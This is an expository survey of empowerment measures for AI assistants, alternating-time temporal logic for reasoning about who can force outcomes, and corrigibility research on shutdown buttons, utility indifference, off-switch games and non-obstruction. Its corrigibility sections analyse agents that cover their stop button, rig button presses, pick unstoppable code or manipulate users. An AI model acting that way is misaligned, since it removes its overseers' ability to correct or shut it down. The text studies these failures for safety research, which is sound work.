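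An assistant could use this measure to help a person without knowing what the person wants. In 2020, Du and colleagues proposed adding the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the program Du's group built replaced channel capacity with a measure of how varied the person's reachable final states were. In 2024, Myers and colleagues developed a version that scales to larger problems. It uses *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. A neural network can learn to estimate it from recorded actions and the states that followed them.

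Without the maximum, the measure again depends on the operator's habits. An operator who always waits has an effective empowerment of 0 in both the sound plant and the stuck one. In the sound plant, the value is 0.47 bits if the operator steers one time in ten and 1 bit if they steer half the time. An assistant that maximises this quantity could therefore increase it by making people less predictable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that maximising directed information requires random actions, which a person pursuing a goal tends to avoid.

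Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Their method needs only existing programs that people wrote:

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how probable the rest of the text is, and find the longest next stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.
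3. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch and then stop.

The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about the programmer's choices, so the assistant should write it and stop at the next point where the programmer has a decision to make.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted, although it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. In a separate test, another language model simulated the programmer on difficult coding problems. Its success rate with this assistant was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant given ordinary fine-tuning.

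The study was small, and the method does not compute the capacity of the channel from the programmer's actions to the finished program. Ellis and colleagues prove only that, under certain assumptions, the method gives an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a piece of text. The results are therefore better evidence for leaving decisions to the programmer than for the formula.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses "disempowerment" in a broader sense unrelated to channels. It found that severe cases made up a small percentage of conversations, but that there are so many users that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations still happen every day. It also warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may undermine users' empowerment in the long term.

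### At a bystander's expense

An assistant that empowers one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in grid worlds of 5 by 5 cells with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Then they compared the bystander's empowerment with its value under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

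| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes onto the bystander's goal and then stood there. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user.

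The gap in the last row may come from how the assistants modelled the bystander. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant that maximised empowerment already allowed for its movements. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated these movements as noise, which it could remove by freezing the bystander. On this evidence, maximising the user's empowerment was less harmful when the assistant was powerful, but it still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts.

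They also tried maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the first objective had disempowered the bystander, this objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward with it. A large gain for the user can also outweigh a total loss for the bystander in the sum, and the assistant has to know what actions each bystander could take.

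### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Increasing a person's empowerment can leave them with less of what they want, even when a robot has only one person to help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example with four possible goals, three time steps and two ways for the robot to set up the controls. In the first setup, a board of seven switches works, but every route to a goal is blocked. The person can flip any one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible runs, or 9 bits. In the second setup, the switches are dead and the routes work. The person can reach any of the four goals at any of three times, or none, which makes 13 runs, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the first setup, where the person can't reach any goal.

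Rewiring causes a similar problem. If someone swaps what the two buttons on a panel do, the amount of information that passes from buttons to outcomes stays the same, but a person who doesn't know about the swap gets the wrong result every time.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore define power by goals. They let C(g) be the probability that a person who pursued the goal g would reach it, with a discount for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Individual power is

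I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals the person might have. Because ζ is greater than 1, reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, four goals that each succeed half the time count as much as one certain goal.

Heitzig and Potham work out how a robot that tends to choose actions that give humans high power would behave in some simple situations. For example, it would limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a person chooses the right item from a menu of k items with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how careful the person is. The person's power is greatest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 items for β = 3 and ζ = 2. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many items as it could.

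Their robot would also check some orders before carrying them out. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot asks for one confirmation, because the discounted probability of getting the intended result is then 0.964, compared with 0.89 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks for two.

To combine several people's power, they use −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum is over people and ξ sets how much weight the least powerful get. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, the total is below 0 however powerful the other becomes. This rules out some trades that simply adding up people's power would allow, such as giving a user more control by taking away a bystander's last choice.

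Counting goals does not by itself solve the problem of the timing pair. Heitzig and Potham require that power depend only on how well a person can reach goals, not on which goals they are. If there is one goal for each reading, the crew with the sound cable can reach "risky" and "safe", the crew with the broken cable can reach "risky" and "aground", and both have the same power. The measure favours the ship with the sound cable only if more goals require a safe ship than a wrecked one. This is plausible for real crews, since people can do very little with a wreck, but the designer has to build this imbalance into the list of goals or model what happens after the ship runs aground.

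The list of goals can also be a weak point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the choice of goals, and say that none of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham also worry that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this made those people's goals easier to achieve, that it would usually disable a button that destroys it, and that it might gain more power for itself than for the people it helps. An earlier paper on the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a learning experiment in a grid world and calls for tests with real people in large environments.

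Both papers also raise the possibility that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate world model, in which people appear to have more power than they do. For the plant, the model without the trap would be convenient because it gives every operator the power to shut the plant down, although one in ten doesn't have it.

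## Whose choices the branches stand for

When several people or machines act in the same world, AG EF safe can be true even though nobody can reach safety alone, because E requires only that some continuation leads to safety, regardless of whose choices produce it. For example, freedom always remains possible for a prisoner in a locked cell if the jailer could unlock the door at any time.

### Two switches

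Suppose a person wants to be able to turn off a machine, which stays off once it is off. At each step while it is on, the person can press a button or leave it alone, and the machine's software can accept or block a stop signal. Two models describe the wiring:

- *Shared switch*: the machine turns off if the person presses and the software accepts. Otherwise it stays on.
- *Direct switch*: the machine turns off if the person presses, whatever the software does. Otherwise it stays on.

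Both models have the steps on → on, on → off and off → off. Matching each state with the state of the same name is a bisimulation, so the same CTL\* goals hold in both models, including AG EF off. But the person can turn the machine off without the software's cooperation only in the model where the switch is direct. An agent could match its old and new models by bisimulation, the strictest comparison in van Glabbeek's order, and still lose the goal that the person can do this.

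Labelling each step with the moves that produced it would distinguish the two switches, because pressing while the software blocks leads to "on" in one and "off" in the other. But a label such as "press" doesn't identify who presses. If the software controlled the button of the direct switch, the labelled steps would be the same, but the person would have no influence.

### Games with named players

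In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) extend the model to show whose choices the branches stand for. Their *concurrent game structures* have states and labels, a set of players, and a list of moves for each player in each state. All players move at once, and their combined moves determine the next state. To include chance events, a modeller has to treat chance as another player.

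A strategy gives a player a move for every sequence of states so far. For a group C of players, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of C have strategies that make ψ true on every resulting run, whatever the other players do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) puts ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ in front of each temporal operator, as CTL does with E and A. Its extension ATL\* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, as CTL\* does after E and A.

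⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as E if C contains all the players, and the same as A if C is empty. EF off is therefore a claim about what the person and the software could do together. The person's own goal is AG ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off, which is true only of the direct switch.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman discuss an example from the verification of Gigamax, a computer with several processors. To rule out states in which a processor *a* is permanently blocked from a memory cell, engineers required AG(EF read ∧ EF write). This goal is met if all the processors could cooperate to let *a* read and write. AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write) instead requires that *a* can get access whatever the others do. They call the first goal "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility".

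The stronger kind of goal also still holds when a model gains new parts. A state that a component can reach on some continuation may become unreachable in a larger system, but a component that can guarantee reaching the state in any environment can still do so there.

A small change in the order of moves can change what a player can force without changing which runs are possible. In one of the paper's examples, a process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y. In the first game, the environment chooses the next y independently of the next x. In the second, the environment's choice of the next y may depend on the next x. Both games allow the same runs, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal forever.

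Being able to guarantee an outcome is also different from others being unable to prevent it. Suppose two players each choose 1 or 2 at the same time, and p is true at the next step if their choices match. Player 1 has no move that guarantees p, and player 2 has no move that prevents it. If the players take turns instead, one player can guarantee an outcome whenever the other cannot prevent it.

### Working out what a group can force

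An algorithm for ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off works backwards from the goal:

1. Start with the set of states in which the machine is off.
2. Add every state in which the person has a move that leads into the set whatever the software does.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops growing.

With the direct switch, pressing leads from "on" to "off" whether the software accepts or blocks, so step 2 adds "on". With the shared switch, not pressing always leads back to "on", and pressing does too if the software blocks, so the set never grows. If we run the algorithm for the person and the software together, step 2 adds "on" in both models, which is the same result as for EF off.

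This method takes time proportional to the size of the game times the length of the formula. Checking ATL\* formulas can take doubly exponential time, though researchers are still building tools for it, such as the one described in *ATL\*AS* (2025).

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ sets a strict standard, since C must succeed even if the other players are as obstructive as the rules permit. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman show how to relax it with fairness assumptions. In their railway example, a train can request permission to enter a crossing, and a controller can grant, refuse or delay the request. The train cannot guarantee that it will ever enter. Under strong fairness, the controller cannot refuse repeated requests forever, so the train can get in if it keeps asking. Weak fairness is not enough, because the controller can satisfy it by refusing each request at once, so that none stays pending forever. Even strong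 fairness sets no deadline, so it is a poor guarantee for someone who needs to stop a machine today.

### Matching what each group can force

To preserve goals about ability, a comparison of models has to match the players' powers as well as the steps. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, introduced *alternating bisimulation* for this purpose. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007), in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, give a version for concurrent game structures. A relation R is an alternating bisimulation for a group C if, whenever it matches s with t,

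1. s and t have the same labels;
2. for every joint move of C in s, there is a joint move of C in t such that R matches every state that can then follow t with some state that could have followed s;
3. the same holds with s and t exchanged.

In the second condition, C's answering move must work against every reply from the other players. A single-player game has no such replies, so the definition reduces to ordinary bisimulation.

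If such a relation matches two states, they satisfy the same ATL formulas in which C is the only group. If a single relation meets the conditions for every group, the states it matches satisfy all the same ATL formulas.

No alternating bisimulation for the person relates the two switches:

1. The labels allow "on" to match only "on", and "off" to match only "off".
2. With the direct switch, the person can press, and the only state that can follow is "off".
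3. With the shared switch, the person must answer with a move that can lead only to "off".
4. Pressing can lead to "on" if the software blocks, and not pressing always leads to "on", so neither move works.

The match works in one direction. Whatever the person can force with the shared switch, they can also force with the direct one. For the software, the direction is reversed:

| Players | Can force with the shared switch | Can force with the direct switch |
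|---|---|---|
| Person | on | on, off |
| Software | on | neither |
| Both together | on, off | on, off |

Checking the players one at a time is not enough. Suppose that in one model a machine stops exactly when an operator and a supervisor both press their buttons, and in a second model the software must also accept. The operator and the supervisor individually have the same power in both models, because either can keep the machine running by not pressing and neither can stop it alone. Together they can stop it only in the first model. *Alternating Refinement Relations* shows more generally that two groups can each achieve as much in one game as in another and still achieve less together.

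For a given group, a computer can check an alternating match in polynomial time. The main burden on an agent that changes its world model is the information it needs, since it has to know which moves each player has as well as which events can follow which.

### When two games are the same

The logician Johan van Benthem has asked when two games are the same, and his answer depends on how closely we look. One of his examples uses the logical law that "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". We can turn it into a story about dinner:

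- In the first game, Anna decides whether to eat at home or go out. If they go out, Ben chooses Thai food or pizza.
- In the second game, Ben names Thai food or pizza. Anna then decides whether to have that or eat at home.

Each player can guarantee the same final outcomes in both games. Anna can make sure they eat at home, or make sure they go out. Ben can make sure they don't have pizza, or make sure they don't have Thai food. Someone interested only in the final outcome could treat the games as identical.

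But only the first game can reach a point at which Ben alone decides between Thai food and pizza. So the ATL formula EF(⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩F Thai ∧ ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩F pizza) is true in the first game and false in the second. The games are related in the same way as the open and closed junctions, except that they differ along the way in a player's power instead of in which roads are open.

Alur and colleagues define a comparison that lies between these two, based on the sets of traces that a group can enforce. Like trace equivalence, it preserves goals in which a linear formula follows a single ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, but it can fail to preserve goals that nest one ability inside another. It is also much harder to check than alternating simulation, taking exponential time in the worst case.

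### Abilities that people cannot use

A person may have a winning strategy and not know which one it is. Suppose a control panel has a red button and a green one. One stops the machine, and the other locks the panel. Someone wired the panel earlier, and the person can't see how. Each possible state has a button that works, so ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off is true, but the person can only guess which one it is.

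Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, represent this by recording which states each player can't tell apart. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same move in all such states. They distinguish two kinds of ability:

- *Objective ability*: some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state.
- *Subjective ability*: some uniform strategy succeeds from every state that the group considers possible.

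At the panel, "press red" is a uniform strategy. If red is the stop button, the person has the objective ability to stop the machine. They lack the subjective ability, because neither "press red" nor "press green" works under both wirings. In the paper's example, an election official who can't see how a voter has voted may be able to make candidate 1 win by publishing the result. This is only an objective ability, since the same act would elect the other candidate in states the official can't distinguish from the actual one.

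In the timing pair, if we treat chance as an opposing player, the crew in the late model can never guarantee safety by steering, because the rudder may not respond. The crew in the early model can guarantee it if the cable is sound. So if we count objective ability, "at some risky reading, the crew can force safety" is true only of the early model, whereas AG(risky → EF safe) is true only of the late one. Neither crew has the subjective ability to reach safety, since the crew in the early model can't tell a sound cable from a broken one. For a goal about what the crew can knowingly guarantee, it therefore makes no difference whether chance decides early or late.

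Limited information also makes abilities harder to check. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman prove that if cooperating players each see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide all ATL goals. Belardinelli and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that strategies depend only on the current state, with any relevant memory stored in that state.

Their bisimulation for a group C has to match whole clusters of states. A cluster contains all the states linked by a chain in which, at each link, some member of C can't tell the two states apart. Matched states must have equal labels and matching sets of lookalikes. Every strategy on one cluster must have a single translation that works throughout the matching cluster. States from different clusters may not match the same state.

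The last condition corrects an error in an earlier version of the definition, which two games exposed. In one game, an agent must choose *a* on its first visit to a certain situation and *b* on its second, but the two visits look the same. In the other game, the visits look different. The earlier definition matched the two games, although an agent without memory can reach its goal only in the game where the visits look different.

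The corrected match preserves every ATL\* goal in which C is the only group, for both objective and subjective ability. It is stricter than necessary, because some games that satisfy the same formulas fail to match. Bulling and Jamroga showed that different concepts of ability lead to different logics, so a modeller needs to decide which concept a goal uses before choosing a match.

Belardinelli and colleagues used their method to check whether ThreeBallot, a voting system that doesn't use cryptography, has *coercion resistance*. This property requires that whatever a coercer does, the voter can still vote as they wish while appearing to comply. Simplifying the model with a bisimulation let the researchers handle five voters and two candidates, or three voters and four candidates. An earlier analysis by other means had stopped at three voters and two candidates.

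### Strategies that bind the player

In ATL, players can change their strategies later. Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with an agent *a* that can use a shared resource only once. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p means that *a* can ensure that it can always take control of the resource at the next step. The formula is true because *a* can wait forever, and at each moment it could stop waiting and take the resource.

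Whether this reading is right depends on the goal. Someone who keeps a fire extinguisher on the wall has this kind of ability and may never want to use it. But a program that controls a machine follows fixed rules, and it keeps following them even when a formula refers to an alternative. For such cases, Ågotnes and colleagues propose *irrevocable strategies*. They remove an agent's other moves from the model once it chooses a strategy, then evaluate the rest of the formula in what is left. The formula about the resource is then false, because an agent committed to waiting can't take the resource and one committed to taking it uses it up.

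Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman describe a related language, *game logic*, which separates the choice of a strategy from the operators E and A. It can express, for example, that the software has a strategy under which the machine may stay on forever and may also turn off, depending on the person. They show that ATL\* cannot express a goal of this general form, in which one strategy must leave two different futures open. For similar reasons, Chitta Baral and Jicheng Zhao added quantifiers over policies to CTL\*, so that designers could state goals for agents whose actions have uncertain effects. One such goal is that the agent's own policy must reach safety whenever some policy would guarantee it.

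Alternating bisimulation doesn't preserve goals about binding strategies. Ågotnes and colleagues prove this with two small games, which we can adapt to the machine. Suppose the person presses either "stop" or "continue", and the software then either halts the machine or lets it run. The detailed model has one state for each press. Both states are labelled "pressed", and the software has the same moves in both. An alternating bisimulation matches the two states, so a modeller might merge them.

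In the detailed model, the software can commit to halting after "stop" and running on after "continue", which lets the person decide what happens. In the merged model, the software's strategy gives the same move after either press, because both presses produce the same sequence of states. No commitment by the software can put the person in control, even though the two models satisfy the same ATL goals. This matters for theories of corrigibility, which concern whether AI systems will let people correct them, because a simplified model can leave out information the software needs to obey.

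## Keeping humans able to correct or stop an AI

Software can obey every stop signal it receives and still leave people unable to stop it. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that such a system should tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems. The last requirement is a goal about what remains possible, while the others mostly concern what the system does.

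Keeping an AI stoppable is difficult because a stopped machine can do nothing more for almost any goal it was given. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an argument that agents tend to avoid states that lead only to themselves, since entering one gives up every other option. Being off is such a state, so by this argument the machine would tend to avoid it, while the person wants it to stay reachable.

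### Two ways to specify a stop button

Consider a game between a person and a machine. The machine moves first, and either leaves its stop button open or covers it for good. If the button is open, the person can press it or wait at every later step. If it is covered, the person can only wait. Here are two ways to say that the machine should be stoppable:

- *Run specification*: whenever the person presses the button, the machine is off at the next step, or G(pressed → X off).
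- *Ability specification*: at every point, the person can bring about a halt, or AG ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off.

For each rule the machine might follow, we can delete the moves the rule excludes and check both specifications on the remaining game.

| Machine's rule | Run specification | Ability specification |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button open, halt at the first press | met | met |
| Cover the button | met | not met |
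| Leave the button open, halt only at the second press | not met | met |

The machine that covers the button meets the run specification because nobody ever presses the button. The machine that needs two presses fails the specification because the person may press once and give up. However, the person can always stop this second machine by pressing again.

A designer could add a second run requirement, that the button is never covered. This is enough here because covering the button is the only way to lose the ability. In a larger model, the designer would have to find and list every state in which the person can no longer stop the machine, whereas the ability specification identifies those states without a list. Soares and colleagues also object to such lists when they are used as penalties, because an agent that still has a reason to interfere will look for methods that the list missed,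 and "any code that runs the search seems dangerous", even if the search fails.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the same distinction with probabilities. In their model, the AI makes a decision, the human then asks it to shut down (H = 0) or doesn't, the AI makes a second decision, and it either shuts down (S = 0) or carries on. An AI is obedient "on distribution" if P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, meaning that it never carries on after the human asks it to shut down. It is *obedient* if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that it is certain to shut down when we set H to 0 ourselves, whatever the human would otherwise have done. If the human never asks, the first condition holds trivially, but the second can still fail.

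The covered button meets the first condition but fails the second, as long as H stands for the person's decision to stop the machine. If H stood for the button going down, setting H directly would bypass the cover, and the machine would count as obedient.

### Making an agent indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues tried to remove the agent's reason for interfering. Their agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It has a utility function U_N for its normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. They prove that this fails because the agent will accept some loss in its work to make a press less likely if a shutdown scores too low, and will accept a loss to make a press more likely if it scores too high.

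*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adds a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Both cases then have the same expected value, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. The correction is fixed before the second action, so an agent that observes a press still maximises U_S and shuts down. Until it observes a press, it acts like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press.

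This certainty causes both of the known failures. For the first, suppose that the agent is writing software for construction machinery. With version A, the machinery stops on command. This version is worth 10 under U_N, and 0 under U_S if someone presses the button. Version B is a little quicker to write, so it is worth 10.1 under U_N, but the machinery can't be stopped, so it is worth −1,000 under U_S if someone presses the button. The correction is 10 for version A and 1,010.1 for version B. Whether or not anyone presses the button, version B therefore has a total value of 10.1 and version A has 10, so the agent chooses version B. Soares and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

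The second failure is called managing the news. A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

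*Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, replaces "given no press" with "if we set the request by hand". The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)]

When the request is set by hand, building the arm leaves the coin's expected value at 5, so the agent has no reason to build it. The two versions of the software now score 10 + 0 and 10.1 − 1,000, and the agent writes the one that stops. Utility indifference ranks first actions only by what happens on runs without a press, whereas causal indifference scores each policy on both branches, even if one of them may never occur. Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know before they decide. Carey and Everitt can prove that it leads to the control they want only by assuming that an indifferent agent leaves the human in a good enough position to ask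 for shutdown when needed.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) also removes the gain from resisting. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goals without losing any reward, and pursues that predicted reward myopically. Actually preventing an update adds nothing, because the prediction already assumes no update. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and, using prompts, in language models. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agent then has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, but in a hostile universe something else may be strong enough to break it.

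### The off-switch game

An agent might also leave its off switch alone because the human's decision to use it is informative. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that being off is worth 0.

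1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
2. Switching itself off is worth 0.
3. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a human who knows what the action is worth allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

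Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 20e = 6 − 14e. This falls below 0 once e is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The robot then switches itself off, since acting at once is still worth only −2. It bypasses the human only if acting has a positive expected value, as in the second and third rows here:

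| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | What happens when errors are frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | switches itself off if e is above 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | acts without waiting if e is above 33% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | acts without waiting if e is above 2% |

A robot that is nearly sure of itself defers only to a nearly perfect human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

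σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks if the human's choices have little to do with the action's value. Sometimes it should shrink. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

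Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful. The uncertainty also doesn't last if the robot keeps learning. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is uncertain only about what produces it. It would find out which drugs work best and then resist being turned off, because it was never uncertain about the goal itself, which is the mistake its programmers want to correct.

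Shared goals and a rational human don't guarantee deference either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown if each side sees only part of the situation, and that measures that look helpful can make this worse. For instance, suppose an action is worth −2 on average, but the robot has private evidence that it is worth +10 this time. The robot gains nothing by asking the human first, and it loses 10 if the human goes by the average and switches it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals preferences that the robot learns from. It finds that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

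In all these games, the robot's objective concerns only outcomes. The human keeps the ability to stop it as long as, given the robot's beliefs, the expected benefit of that ability exceeds the expected harm from the human's mistakes.

### What if the person had wanted something else?

Alexander Turner, who also proposed attainable utility preservation, suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible AI because they want AI that doesn't get in their way, whatever their goals turn out to be. He called this *non-obstruction*. A driverless car that always takes the north road leaves a passenger who wants to go north better off than on foot, but it obstructs anyone who wants to go south and can't get out. A log of successful trips north doesn't reveal this obstruction, because detecting it requires asking what would have happened if the same passenger had wanted something else.

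In Carey and Everitt's formal version, an AI is non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutting down would under every change to the human's utility function in a given list. The human's behaviour changes along with the utility function, but the AI's policy stays fixed across the different futures that could result.

They relate non-obstruction to three conditions that together make an AI *shutdown instructable*:

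- *Obedience*: if we set the request to "stop", the AI shuts down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the AI continue is worth less on average than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down would be worth at least 0 on average, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

The human must be vigilant, but the AI's policy must ensure that they are, for example by not misleading them. Any AI that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the human. Whenever continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the AI does at least as well overall as if it always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

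Obedience and vigilance together are also equivalent to non-obstruction, for all changes in the human's wishes and behaviour that don't make the human less vigilant. A weaker condition, *shutdown alignment*, requires only that the AI stop whenever the human would be better off if it did. For example, a chatbot might manipulate the user and do the opposite of what the user then asks, but still stop at the right times because it has inferred what the user values. This chatbot is useful to this user, but if the user's only wish were for it to obey, its value would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

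### Preferences that don't compare long and short lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approaches the problem through the agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), a critical review, sets out Thornley's main theorem. It applies to an agent whose preferences meet some familiar conditions, such as transitivity, and who cares about interfering with the shutdown button only for the results. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

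The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between the two. Thornley therefore proposes agents with preferences only between histories of the same length. They would prefer ten coins in five steps to nine coins in five steps, but have no preference between either of these and one coin in two steps. This lack of preference can't be ordinary indifference:

1. Suppose that the agent is indifferent between one coin in two steps and nine coins in five.
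2. Suppose that it is also indifferent between one coin in two steps and ten coins in five.
3. If indifference is transitive, it must be indifferent between nine and ten coins in five steps, but it prefers ten.

So the agent's preferences have to be incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor rates them equally.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds to behave this way, according to Thorstad. They scored an agent's *neutrality* by the entropy of its history lengths, which is highest when every available length is equally likely. They scored its *usefulness* by comparing the number of coins it collects with the most it could collect for each length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

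Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can either collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that extends the game to five steps and collect ten. A perfectly neutral and useful agent does each half the time and averages 5.5 coins instead of the available 10, and we can widen the gap without limit by adding coins to the longer game. Thornley's supporters can reply that an agent willing to give up a lot for a longer life is the kind they are trying to avoid. Whether the loss is worth accepting then depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations. Thorstad thinks it is unproven that they are likely to. An agent that cares about human preferences will learn something from an urgent request to stop, and may then prefer stopping.

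Thorstad describes Thornley's condition as removing one reason to disable a switch without giving any reason to preserve it. Given two histories of equal length, the agent prefers the one with more coins, even if the switch gets damaged in that history.

### Making the ability itself the objective

*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of Max Harms's posts, argues that corrigibility fails if it has to compete with other goals. For example, if a machine gets 1 point for each coin and a single bonus of 100 points for keeping a person able to stop it, it will give up the bonus for 101 coins. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) develops Harms's idea for large AI models, whose sole objective would be to empower a human in charge to guide and correct them. The human's ability is then part of the objective itself, so the objective constrains the branching structure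 and not just the agent's motives.

An AI with this single target would collect coins only if the person wanted it to. Its designers would still need a way to measure the person's power, and existing measures depend heavily on the world model and on how far ahead the AI looks. In reply to Harms, *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that it is more useful to reduce corrigibility to a bare minimum and solve that first.

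Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the other goals but ranks them. He first proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a class where the agent can either shut down for a reward of 0 forever or rewire itself to receive a reward higher than any other. Some states that people consider catastrophic also have a positive reward in this class, so it isn't surprising that a reward-maximiser prefers a catastrophe to shutting down. The result mainly shows what a badly chosen reward leads to.

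His alternative has five separate terms, in order of priority: waiting for the human, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that the lower terms can't outweigh the first. For example, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and every irreversible move gets the full penalty. An agent that acts without waiting loses 16 points on the first term and can gain at most 13 from the terms for truth, reversibility and the task.

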